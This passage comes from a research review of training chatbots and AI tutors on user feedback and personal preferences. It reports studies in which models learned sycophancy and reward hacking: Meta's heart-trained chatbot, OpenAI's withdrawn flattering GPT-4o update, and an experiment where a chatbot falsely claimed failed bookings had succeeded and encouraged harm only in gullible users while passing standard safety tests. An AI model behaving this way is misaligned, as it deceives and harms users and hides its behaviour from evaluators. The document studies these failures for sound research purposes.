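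An LLM judge with access to the memories predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time and chose the answers with memories too often. A reward model trained on participants' judgments reached 72.8% accuracy on people not included in its training data. Its accuracy with the same weights for everyone suggests that people often agree on when a chatbot should bring up what it knows about them.

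*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found a similar problem with answers personalized using facts about users from real WildChat conversations. Three annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be equal to or worse than generic ones. They considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given request, while language models marked 40% to 60% as relevant. Several LLM judges also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact outright, with openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but this made little difference to the annotators. Like RLHI's judges, the annotators were rating answers meant for other people.

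### Simulated users compared with real ones

Most of the evidence for per-user training comes from simulated users, including all the personalization results for VPL, SPL, P-TTT, CURIO and PAHF, and two of Dong and colleagues' three datasets. MRM and P-GenRM predicted choices that real people had already made. Very few studies asked people to judge answers from a system that had learned from their own earlier feedback. The main ones are PReF's small trial and the much larger PRISM-X.

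The gains are usually smaller with real people than with simulated users. A P-RLHF user vector improved on a shared reward model by 37 points on Personalized Soups and 14 on PersonalLLM, but by only 4 on Reddit. In PRISM-X, the chatbot version barely beat pooled training. Zollo and colleagues defend simulation by comparing PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an artificial image-recognition test that led to progress on real applications. Testing on simulated users can show that a method fails to learn even a simple, consistent preference, but it is much less useful for estimating how many real users would notice an improvement.

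Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using that person's demographics and written descriptions of their values and wishes. One version read the participant's real conversations and ranked the chatbots. The other held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. Averaged over all participants, the two versions' scores for the four chatbots had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with people's scores. But on the comparison that matters most for personalization, the version that read the real conversations put pooled training ahead of personal vectors, while participants slightly favored personal vectors.

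The simulations predicted individual participants' favourites poorly. The first version picked the participant's favourite chatbot 40% of the time and the second 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Presentation order also strongly affected the simulations. The version that held its own conversations ranked the first chatbot in its prompt best 45% of the time and the last 7%, while real people only slightly preferred the last position. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer simulators trained on real people's behaviour may do better.

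The simulated users also wrote more polished and agreeable messages than the participants, revealed more about themselves, and often repeated details from their profiles. Methods tested on such users may therefore appear to need fewer exchanges with a new user than they would in practice.

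## What happens when chatbots are trained to win users' approval

Simulated users can't show what happens when a company trains a chatbot on the reactions of millions of real people. Meta and OpenAI have both published accounts of doing this. Their new models did well with users in live tests, but some developed habits that won approval without helping anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. A common form is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

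### Training on heart reactions

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of replies get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the chatbot to earn more hearts, a method they call RLUF. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. The odds that a person was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

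The researchers took a million examples from real conversations, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Its input includes up to ten earlier turns of the conversation but no record of the individual user. So although RLUF replaces hired raters' approval with users' approval, it still pools everyone's reactions, as standard RLHF does, and doesn't fit the chatbot to each user.

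Across ten versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward those. Han and colleagues therefore combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

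| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% rise means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward score has no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 in the helpfulness model's score corresponds to a predicted chance of about 56% that the baseline's answer would be preferred to the aggressive version's.

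The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye over and over, for example to a user who kept typing gibberish. Users tend to give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. If such replies had stayed twice as likely to receive a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised hearts by only about 2%. The warmer tone probably accounts for much more of the gain.

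### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Meta was more cautious about users' reactions when it trained the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, which Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025 with the stated goal of engagement. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

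In week-long live tests, Meta compared each new version with the one already in use. "Breadth" measured how regularly the average user engaged with the characters, and "depth" measured how much people engaged if they did so at all. Seven of the eight later versions improved both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Training wasn't the only cause, because one version also introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

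The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether the user would keep chatting, but judged these predictions unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer, which trains a reward model to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where flattery and pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with how people use the chatbot, so a model can score a reply on whether it belongs to a romantic role-play, for example, instead of on its quality. The researchers used the predictions of thumbs up and continued chatting only to help select training examples.

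The annotators' rewards also caused problems. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they then kept the win rate below 65%. The next three versions did better, but one failure is weak evidence for where to set the limit.

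Other safeguards included tracking emojis, reply length and stock phrases; automatically checking characters and messages for safety; testing each version with hostile prompts before release; and removing identifying details from the training data. Wrongful refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. However, general ability suffered. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, while the ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 68.0%. Nie and colleagues do not report any measure of whether people benefited from the extra chatting.

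### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI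 had no evidence that it did so in general. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. The model did well on the standard tests, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users in live tests liked the model, as one would expect of a model trained partly to be liked. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when live tests look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

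### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had given a more extreme warning the year before in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from good and bad replies without pairing them. After each round of training, the new model talked to more users and learned from their ratings.

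Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, such as taking up smoking. When it acted as a therapist for people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, it learned to encourage them.

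At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded this kind of behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it and the rest rewarding sound advice. Background details suggested that the 2% were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to advise everyone else properly. Treating both groups alike would have lost it approval from one of them. The model behaved the same way when the background gave a different clue that didn't mention gullibility.

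Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect this. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the clues that triggered its bad advice.

The experiment shows that a small minority of users who reward bad advice is enough for a model to learn to give it, if the model can recognise them. It doesn't show how many real people would reward bad advice, because the researchers had instructed the susceptible users to do so.

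### Why knowing the user could make this worse

A model usually knows nothing about the hired annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But Williams and colleagues point out that users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. A persona, a memory or a user vector gives the chatbot even more information about the user. Williams and colleagues expected a separate adapter for each user to make manipulation even worse.

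Per-user reward models would also remove a protection that pooled training provides. When a pooled reward model can't tell users apart, ratings from the 98% who reward sound advice outweigh those from the 2% who reward encouragement. In a per-user model, other people's ratings don't outweigh the susceptible person's. If someone reliably approves of encouragement to drink, their reward model will score it highly, because the model can't distinguish a weakness from a preference. This would harm users even if training never reduced the chatbot's general ability, so it is a separate problem from the "personalization tax". Per-user training could be an improvement for people who dislike flattery, however, since ratings from people who enjoy it would no longer outweigh theirs.

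Several recent studies tested part of this concern by giving existing models information about a user, without further training on that user's approval. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each from a particular synthetic user, designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing when it shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

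In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students chat with a model for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each, and summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. The table shows the estimated change in the share of answers that found no fault with the narrator, compared with answers given without any context.

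| Model | With the student's conversations | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +4 points | +16 points |

For a fourth model, Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised sycophancy by 25 points, but the profile had no significant effect. Neither significantly changed GPT 5.1's sycophancy. The prompt that introduced the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the student.

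Memory can also do harm by leaving things out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in one conversation and asked a related question later. When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation, it switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one on 5.7% of moral questions. When it instead received notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system, it switched on 41.2%. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. The notes tended to record what the user believed and omit the assistant's objections. Saving the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the whole exchange, reduced the problem.

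*PersistBench* (2026) also covers the risks of storing information other than a user's opinions. Notes about the user's identity can invite flattery, and notes that the user claims expertise can lead a model to defer to views that are clearly wrong.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Safety violations rose slightly even though RLUF included a separate safety reward. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase violations further, but it did reduce helpfulness. OpenAI's experience suggests that adding new rewards can also weaken an existing safeguard. Han and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only for replies that already score highly on helpfulness. This would probably prevent misplaced goodbyes, but it would stop flattery only if the helpfulness model gave flattering replies low scores.

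Filtering the training data has mixed results. Correcting misleading complaints about refusals worked well for WildReward, but Han and colleagues saw little benefit when they tried to filter out similar feedback. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reject harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking task it only changed how the chatbot deceived users. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. Today's models would probably catch more. Williams and colleagues also mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This made the therapy chatbot look safer on standard safety tests, but it remained harmful in the therapy task.

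A limit on drift slows the growth of sycophancy without removing the reason for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how much training changes the chance that a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. In the notation used earlier for the drift penalty, where a larger β means a stricter limit, the change is

p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

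Here p is the chance that the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief before training, m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) for answers that agree, m_correct is the same average for answers that correct the user, and Z is the average for all answers. Suppose a chatbot agrees 10% of the time before training and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. With β at 1, training raises agreement to about 15%. With β at 0.1, the top of the usual range, it raises agreement to 94%. If the chatbot never agreed before training, its rate of agreement would stay at zero.

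Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with users. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to factual questions the user had got wrong. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several drafts made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

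Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep such agreement at its original rate. In the example, the penalty would be 0.5. They proved that this prevents the increase while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they didn't train a chatbot with it. The developer would need a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a user's mistake, which is especially hard for moral and personal questions.

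Delayed feedback addresses the cause more directly, because people can judge advice better once they know how it turned out. In a simulated marketplace, *RLHS* (2025) found that training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction while making them worse off. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that a product had 8K resolution. Training on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next made the chatbot more truthful and left customers better off. This is encouraging, but the effects of relationship advice are slower to appear and harder to trace to the chatbot than a wrong screen resolution, which a shopper can easily discover.

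Developers could use retention (whether users come back) as the delayed measure, but it has the same weakness as hearts, since people may return to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals they would like to explore, although they warn that such long-term signals are hard to predict from individual replies.

Replacing human ratings with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One judge was told to favour avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The resulting models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to show this effect. With randomly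 chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

### The case for listening to users

Hired raters have their own biases, and they don't necessarily want what users want. Han and colleagues argue that raters follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and know whether an answer helped. Raters' judgments can also be very noisy. In an experiment for CharacterFlywheel, reward models trained on raters' choices predicted a single rater's choice only about 60% of the time.

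Hired raters like answers that agree with the user, too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people preferred the more validating of two answers and subtracted how often they preferred the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 among annotators from five countries who took part in a project on diverse values. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, so rewarding it was often appropriate.

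When someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was much larger among Arena visitors, at 23.4 points, than among the crowdworkers (3.4) or the international annotators (−2.3). This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when rating answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and the overall gap was slightly larger among the crowdworkers than among Arena visitors.

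User feedback can also reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update after testing it, but two days of monitoring its use, including users' feedback, showed that something was wrong. Nie and colleagues likewise discovered through live tests that version 12 was worse than its reward scores suggested.

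## Whose feedback trains an AI tutor

The reward for training an AI tutor can come from students' reactions, from teachers' judgments of good teaching, or from how well students perform after a lesson. These signals can conflict. For example, a teacher may approve of a hint that annoys the student and doesn't help them solve the problem. Training takes thousands of judgments, so most studies have used language models in place of the teacher, the student or both.

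### Teaching models to give hints

Chatbots trained to be helpful tend to solve a student's problem straight away. *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Ni and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to change this. It used GPT-4 to write tutoring conversations about biology problems. Before each reply, the tutor had to state whether the student's last answer was right, what to do next (such as giving a hint or the solution), and which part of the problem they had reached.

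The researchers trained smaller models to imitate these conversations. They then had GPT-4 and a smaller model continue the same conversation. If the two disagreed on any of the three decisions, the researchers labeled GPT-4's reply as preferred and the smaller model's reply as rejected. They then trained the smaller model on these pairs with DPO. The paper calls this learning from human preferences, but no teacher or student compared the replies.

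On new conversations, Llama-3.1-8B matched GPT-4's decisions 64% of the time after imitation training alone and 77% after DPO. By the eighth round of a conversation, the imitation-only model had fallen to about 60%, while the DPO version stayed at around 75%.

Sonkar and colleagues also compared how likely each model was to write a hint or a full solution after a wrong answer. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability. The original Llama scored almost the same on both, with 2.02 for hints and 2.04 for solutions. Imitation changed these to 1.77 and 2.44, and DPO to 1.70 and 2.45. Most of the shift towards hints therefore came from imitation, although the researchers credit preference training with a dramatic improvement. The method assumes that GPT-4 always makes the better choice, so it can only teach a model to copy GPT-4's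 teaching.

### Rewarding a correct next answer

A hint can follow every rule of good teaching and still leave the student stuck, so Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues scored replies partly by their expected effect on the student in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025). They used MathDial, a collection of conversations about math problems between crowdworkers acting as tutors and GPT-3.5 acting as the student. For each tutor turn, they gathered four possible replies: the crowdworker's own, one from GPT-4o, and one from each of two smaller Llama models.

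A student model called LLMKT read the conversation and estimated the probability y that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o then marked the reply from 1 to 10 against a rubric, a list of criteria that included accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and not revealing the final answer. The researchers rescaled this mark to a number r between 0 and 1 and combined the two:

s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

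Here λ is the weight on correct answers, normally 0.5. Two replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1 formed a training pair for DPO.

In one example from the test data, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student forgets to subtract the cost.

| Tutor | Reply | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Rubric mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | Mentions the cost and says to try again | 33% | 4 |
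| GPT-4o | Works out the profit on half a dozen, then asks for the total | 59% | 10 |
| Trained model | Asks for $50 divided by 2 | 84% | 10 |

With λ at 0.5, GPT-4o's reply scores 0.80 and the trained model's scores 0.92. GPT-4o received full marks even though it did half the work for the student. The trained model's question is much easier than GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the model raised the predicted chance of success mainly by setting more manageable tasks. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a tutor could also get a high y by asking for sums the student could already do.

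Across the test conversations, the average predicted chance of a correct next answer from the student was 65% for the trained model, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the crowdworkers. The trained model's average rubric mark, 9.4, equalled GPT-4o's. However, LLMKT supplied both the training reward and these predictions, so the trained model may have learned to exploit LLMKT's errors. Given a correct and an incorrect student answer, LLMKT assigns the higher probability to the correct one only 76% of the time.

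Two university students also ranked the replies in each of 50 sets by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. On average they ranked the trained model's replies highest, but their rankings hardly agreed with each other (correlation 0.06) or with LLMKT (0.08). Their judgments therefore give little reason to trust LLMKT's predictions about particular replies.

### Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

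A series of easy questions can produce many correct answers without bringing the student closer to solving the whole problem. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded complete dialogues instead. Their tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, discussed a mathematics problem with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 16 turns. The student then attempted the problem several times. The share of correct attempts is r_sol. LLM judges also checked whether the tutor had given the answer away and whether its guidance had been helpful. If every judge accepted the dialogue, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

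r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

The reward is r_sol for an accepted dialogue and r_sol minus λ for a rejected one. During training, the tutor teaches each problem eight times, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, makes its replies in the dialogues with above-average rewards more likely.

The weight λ determines which dialogues count as better. Here are three invented ones about the same problem:

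| Dialogue | Correct attempts afterwards | Judges accept it | Reward, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor gives the answer | 95% | No | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| Tutor gives useful hints | 60% | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tutor gives weak hints | 10% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With no penalty for giving the answer, that response ranks first. Useful hints rank first when the penalty weight λ is above 0.35. If the tutor finds only weak hints, giving the answer still ranks above them at a λ of 0.5, but the weak hints rank first above 0.85. A very high penalty can therefore produce a tutor that never gives the answer and seldom helps.

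The results on 500 new problems follow this pattern. The first column of figures shows how much higher the simulated student's share of correct attempts was after the dialogue than before.

| Tutor | Rise in correct attempts | Dialogues that gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
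| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Trained only on the judges' approval | 7.6 points | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

A penalty (λ) of 0.5 removed most of the giveaways and reduced improvement by only about five points. A λ of 1.25 did better than 1.0 on both measures, so small differences between settings may be chance. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their small tutor as nearly matching LearnLM. Their tutor helped the simulated student far more than LearnLM did, but it gave away more answers, and a separate model that scores teaching quality rated LearnLM higher.

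The reward measures learning only loosely. The simulated student retries the problem it has just discussed with the whole conversation still in its prompt, like a person retaking a question with the lesson notes open. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to test later whether the student can apply what they learned elsewhere.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026) concludes that learning gain is the right thing to reward but isn't enough by itself. Whether it favours teaching over giving answers depends on how the developer measures learning. The researchers' method, EDUARDO, rewards what the student can do alone. They used it to train tutors with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and the largest received the highest teaching-quality score of all the tutors they tested on MathDial. The student was again a single language model whose weights never changed. The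 researchers note that such a model lacks a human learner's limited working memory, emotions and typical misconceptions.

Records of real students can make the simulation more realistic. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulated chess student on such records and used it to train a tutor. The tutor offered guidance on a real student's bad move, and the simulated student then chose a new move. The reward depended on how much better the new move was according to the chess program Stockfish. Experts rated this tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and above one without reinforcement learning. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. They used a simulator of students in general so that the tutor wouldn't learn one person's quirks.

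### Using teachers' standards

Ordinary RLHF can also work with one teacher's feedback. *PERSA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to comment on programming exercises the way a particular professor does. The model first learned to imitate the professor's written comments. The reward model then learned from pairs in which the preferred comment was the professor's or matched the professor's style. On the professor's dataset of 200 examples, a measure of style match rose from 34.8% to as much as 96.2%.

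PERSA personalizes the tutor to the teacher, and every student on the course gets the same style. In one test, the model's wording overlapped with the professor's by more than 98%. Two people describing the same bug would rarely use such similar wording, so the professor's comments were probably formulaic.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Helpful, Personalized, and Creative AI Tutors*, combined several standards in one reward. Their reward model, HPC-RM, gives each answer a score from 0 to 2 for helpfulness, for personalization and for creativity, using definitions based on education experts' advice. The reward is a weighted sum:

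R = w_h × S_h + w_p × S_p + w_c × S_c, where the weights add up to 1

When the reward is a weighted average, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, an answer that scores 2 for both helpfulness and creativity but 0 for personalization gets 1.33, while an answer that scores 1 on all three gets 1. A tutor could therefore ignore the individual student and still receive a good reward.

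Song and colleagues trained one version of HPC-RM on labels from human experts and another on labels from language models. For helpfulness, the first version matched its reference labels 62% of the time and the second 79%. For personalization, the figures were 84% and 91%. They suggest that the human experts applied the standards inconsistently. That would make the experts' labels harder to predict, but it wouldn't show that language models are better judges of teaching.

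When the researchers used HPC-RM to train a 72-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.1% on PersonaMem, a test of how well models infer users' changing profiles and respond to them. HPC-RM's personalization data was based on synthetic student profiles, so this small gain is weak evidence that the model would adapt better to real students.

#### Goals on different scales

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, tried to balance eight goals: accuracy, not giving away answers, completing the lesson, keeping explanations manageable, guiding with questions, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. A plain average has a hidden bias, because goals whose scores vary widely between dialogues have more influence than goals whose scores barely vary. PEARL avoids this by comparing dialogues on each goal separately. For goal k and dialogue i,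 it calculates

A_k(i) = (score of dialogue i − average score) / standard deviation

and then averages A_k(i) over the eight goals. Here is an invented example with three dialogues and two goals:

| Dialogue | Withholding answers | Guiding with questions | Plain average | PEARL's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.97 |

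Dialogue A has the highest plain average because of its score for withholding answers, but PEARL puts B first because B is the only dialogue that stands out on questioning. PEARL's calculation can also magnify meaningless differences when all the scores are nearly equal, so PEARL first rounds each score to one of five levels.

Adding the separate comparisons raised the score for withholding answers from 74.1 to 84.7 out of 100, and the overall average from 88.6 to 91.0, as measured by PEARL's own reward model. But reinforcement learning had also lengthened the average lesson from about 7 rounds to 17. A penalty for long dialogues brought this back to 7, though it made guidance and adaptation somewhat worse.

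This reward model learned from scores assigned by Gemini 3 Pro. On 300 pairs of dialogues, it agreed with two experienced teachers 82% of the time. HPC-RM agreed with them only 46% of the time, but its designers had trained it to score single answers rather than whole lessons.

Teachers also compared PEARL's lessons with those of other tutors without knowing which tutor had given each lesson. They preferred PEARL to the same 30-billion-parameter model without the training by 64% to 31%. But they preferred two general-purpose models that the researchers had instructed to teach by asking questions, choosing GPT-5.1 over PEARL by 52% to 38% and Gemini 3 Flash over PEARL by 56% to 38%. A developer who can use a stronger general model may get better results from a good prompt than from training a smaller tutor.

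### Learning from students' reactions

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to personal RLHF for tutors. Its method, PLF, trains two adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. One explains and demonstrates (direct instruction), while the other asks questions and lets the student reason (guided questioning). After each student reply, a small network called a router uses the conversation to select which adapter answers next.

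Each adapter practised on simulated students who wanted its style of teaching. A student played by Qwen3.5-27B might object, "You're just telling me facts again; ask me a real question instead." PLF turns such reactions into training with a form of self-distillation, the technique Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from a user's next message. The original model, with its weights fixed, reads a description of the intended style and the student's reaction, and estimates what the tutor should have said. The adapter sees neither, and training minimises

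g × sum over tokens of KL(π_original(token | dialogue, style, reaction) ‖ π_adapter(token | dialogue))

The gate g is 0 when the student was satisfied and 1 when the reply needed improvement. By the end of training, the gate was skipping about half of the direct tutor's replies and two thirds of the guided tutor's.

Some students answer every hint with "just tell me". With separate adapters, their complaints train only the direct adapter, so they don't discourage hints for everyone else. This solves only part of the problem, because the router can then give these students more explanations whether or not explanations help them learn.

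#### Wins, losses and satisfaction

Shen and colleagues tested PLF on 500 lesson openings, once with a simulated student who preferred direct instruction and once with one who preferred guided questioning. An LLM judge compared complete lessons and chose the one that better suited the student's preference. The table shows PLF's win rates, with each tie counted as half a win.

| PLF against | Students who prefer direct instruction | Students who prefer questions | All students |
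|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct instruction | 44.4% | 80.9% | 62.7% |
| Always guided questioning | 89.6% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| The original model | 54.8% | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| A style description in the prompt, chosen by the same router | 55.5% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| Adapters trained without students' reactions | 55.0% | 57.4% | 56.2% |

PLF beat each fixed style overall because neither style suits everyone. But for students who preferred direct instruction, it lost to the adapter that always taught that way. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 40.6% to 48.4%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The router sometimes picks the wrong style, and a tutor that asked students at the start which style they preferred could avoid many of those mistakes. However, students would have to know their preference, and it would have to stay the same.

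Shen and colleagues defined satisfaction as the share of a student's replies that contained no objection to the tutor. It was 75.6% for the original model, 79.8% when the router chose a style description for the prompt, and 82.1% for PLF. Choosing the style therefore added 4.2 points, and training the adapters added another 2.3, which is one fewer objection in about 43 replies, or roughly every five lessons of eight turns. PLF also made slightly fewer factual errors than the version with style descriptions (7.1% of replies against 8.1%).

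Three volunteers compared 100 pairs of lessons, each with one lesson from PLF and one from the version with style descriptions. By majority vote, PLF won 47, lost 35 and tied 18, a difference chance could easily produce. The volunteers were also judging what would suit a simulated student. Shen and colleagues warn against treating simulated satisfaction as evidence that people learn.

They also changed the simulated student's preference partway through each lesson without announcing it. PLF switched to the right style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of lessons and never switched in 33.8%. It was slower to detect the change when the student started to want direct explanations. Even so, student satisfaction with PLF over the whole lesson was 76.7%, compared with 73.0% for the original model and 79.2% for a version told about the change in advance. Real students complain less openly than these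 simulated ones, so a router would probably take longer to detect a change in their preferences.

#### Combining more than two styles

Two styles are a coarse description of how people like to learn. In a separate experiment on ordinary chat requests, Shen and colleagues trained four adapters (warm, impersonal, concise and thorough) and mixed their weights, as Personalized Soups does. For an answer that is both warm and concise, they used

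0.75 × warm + 0.75 × concise − 0.25 × impersonal − 0.25 × thorough

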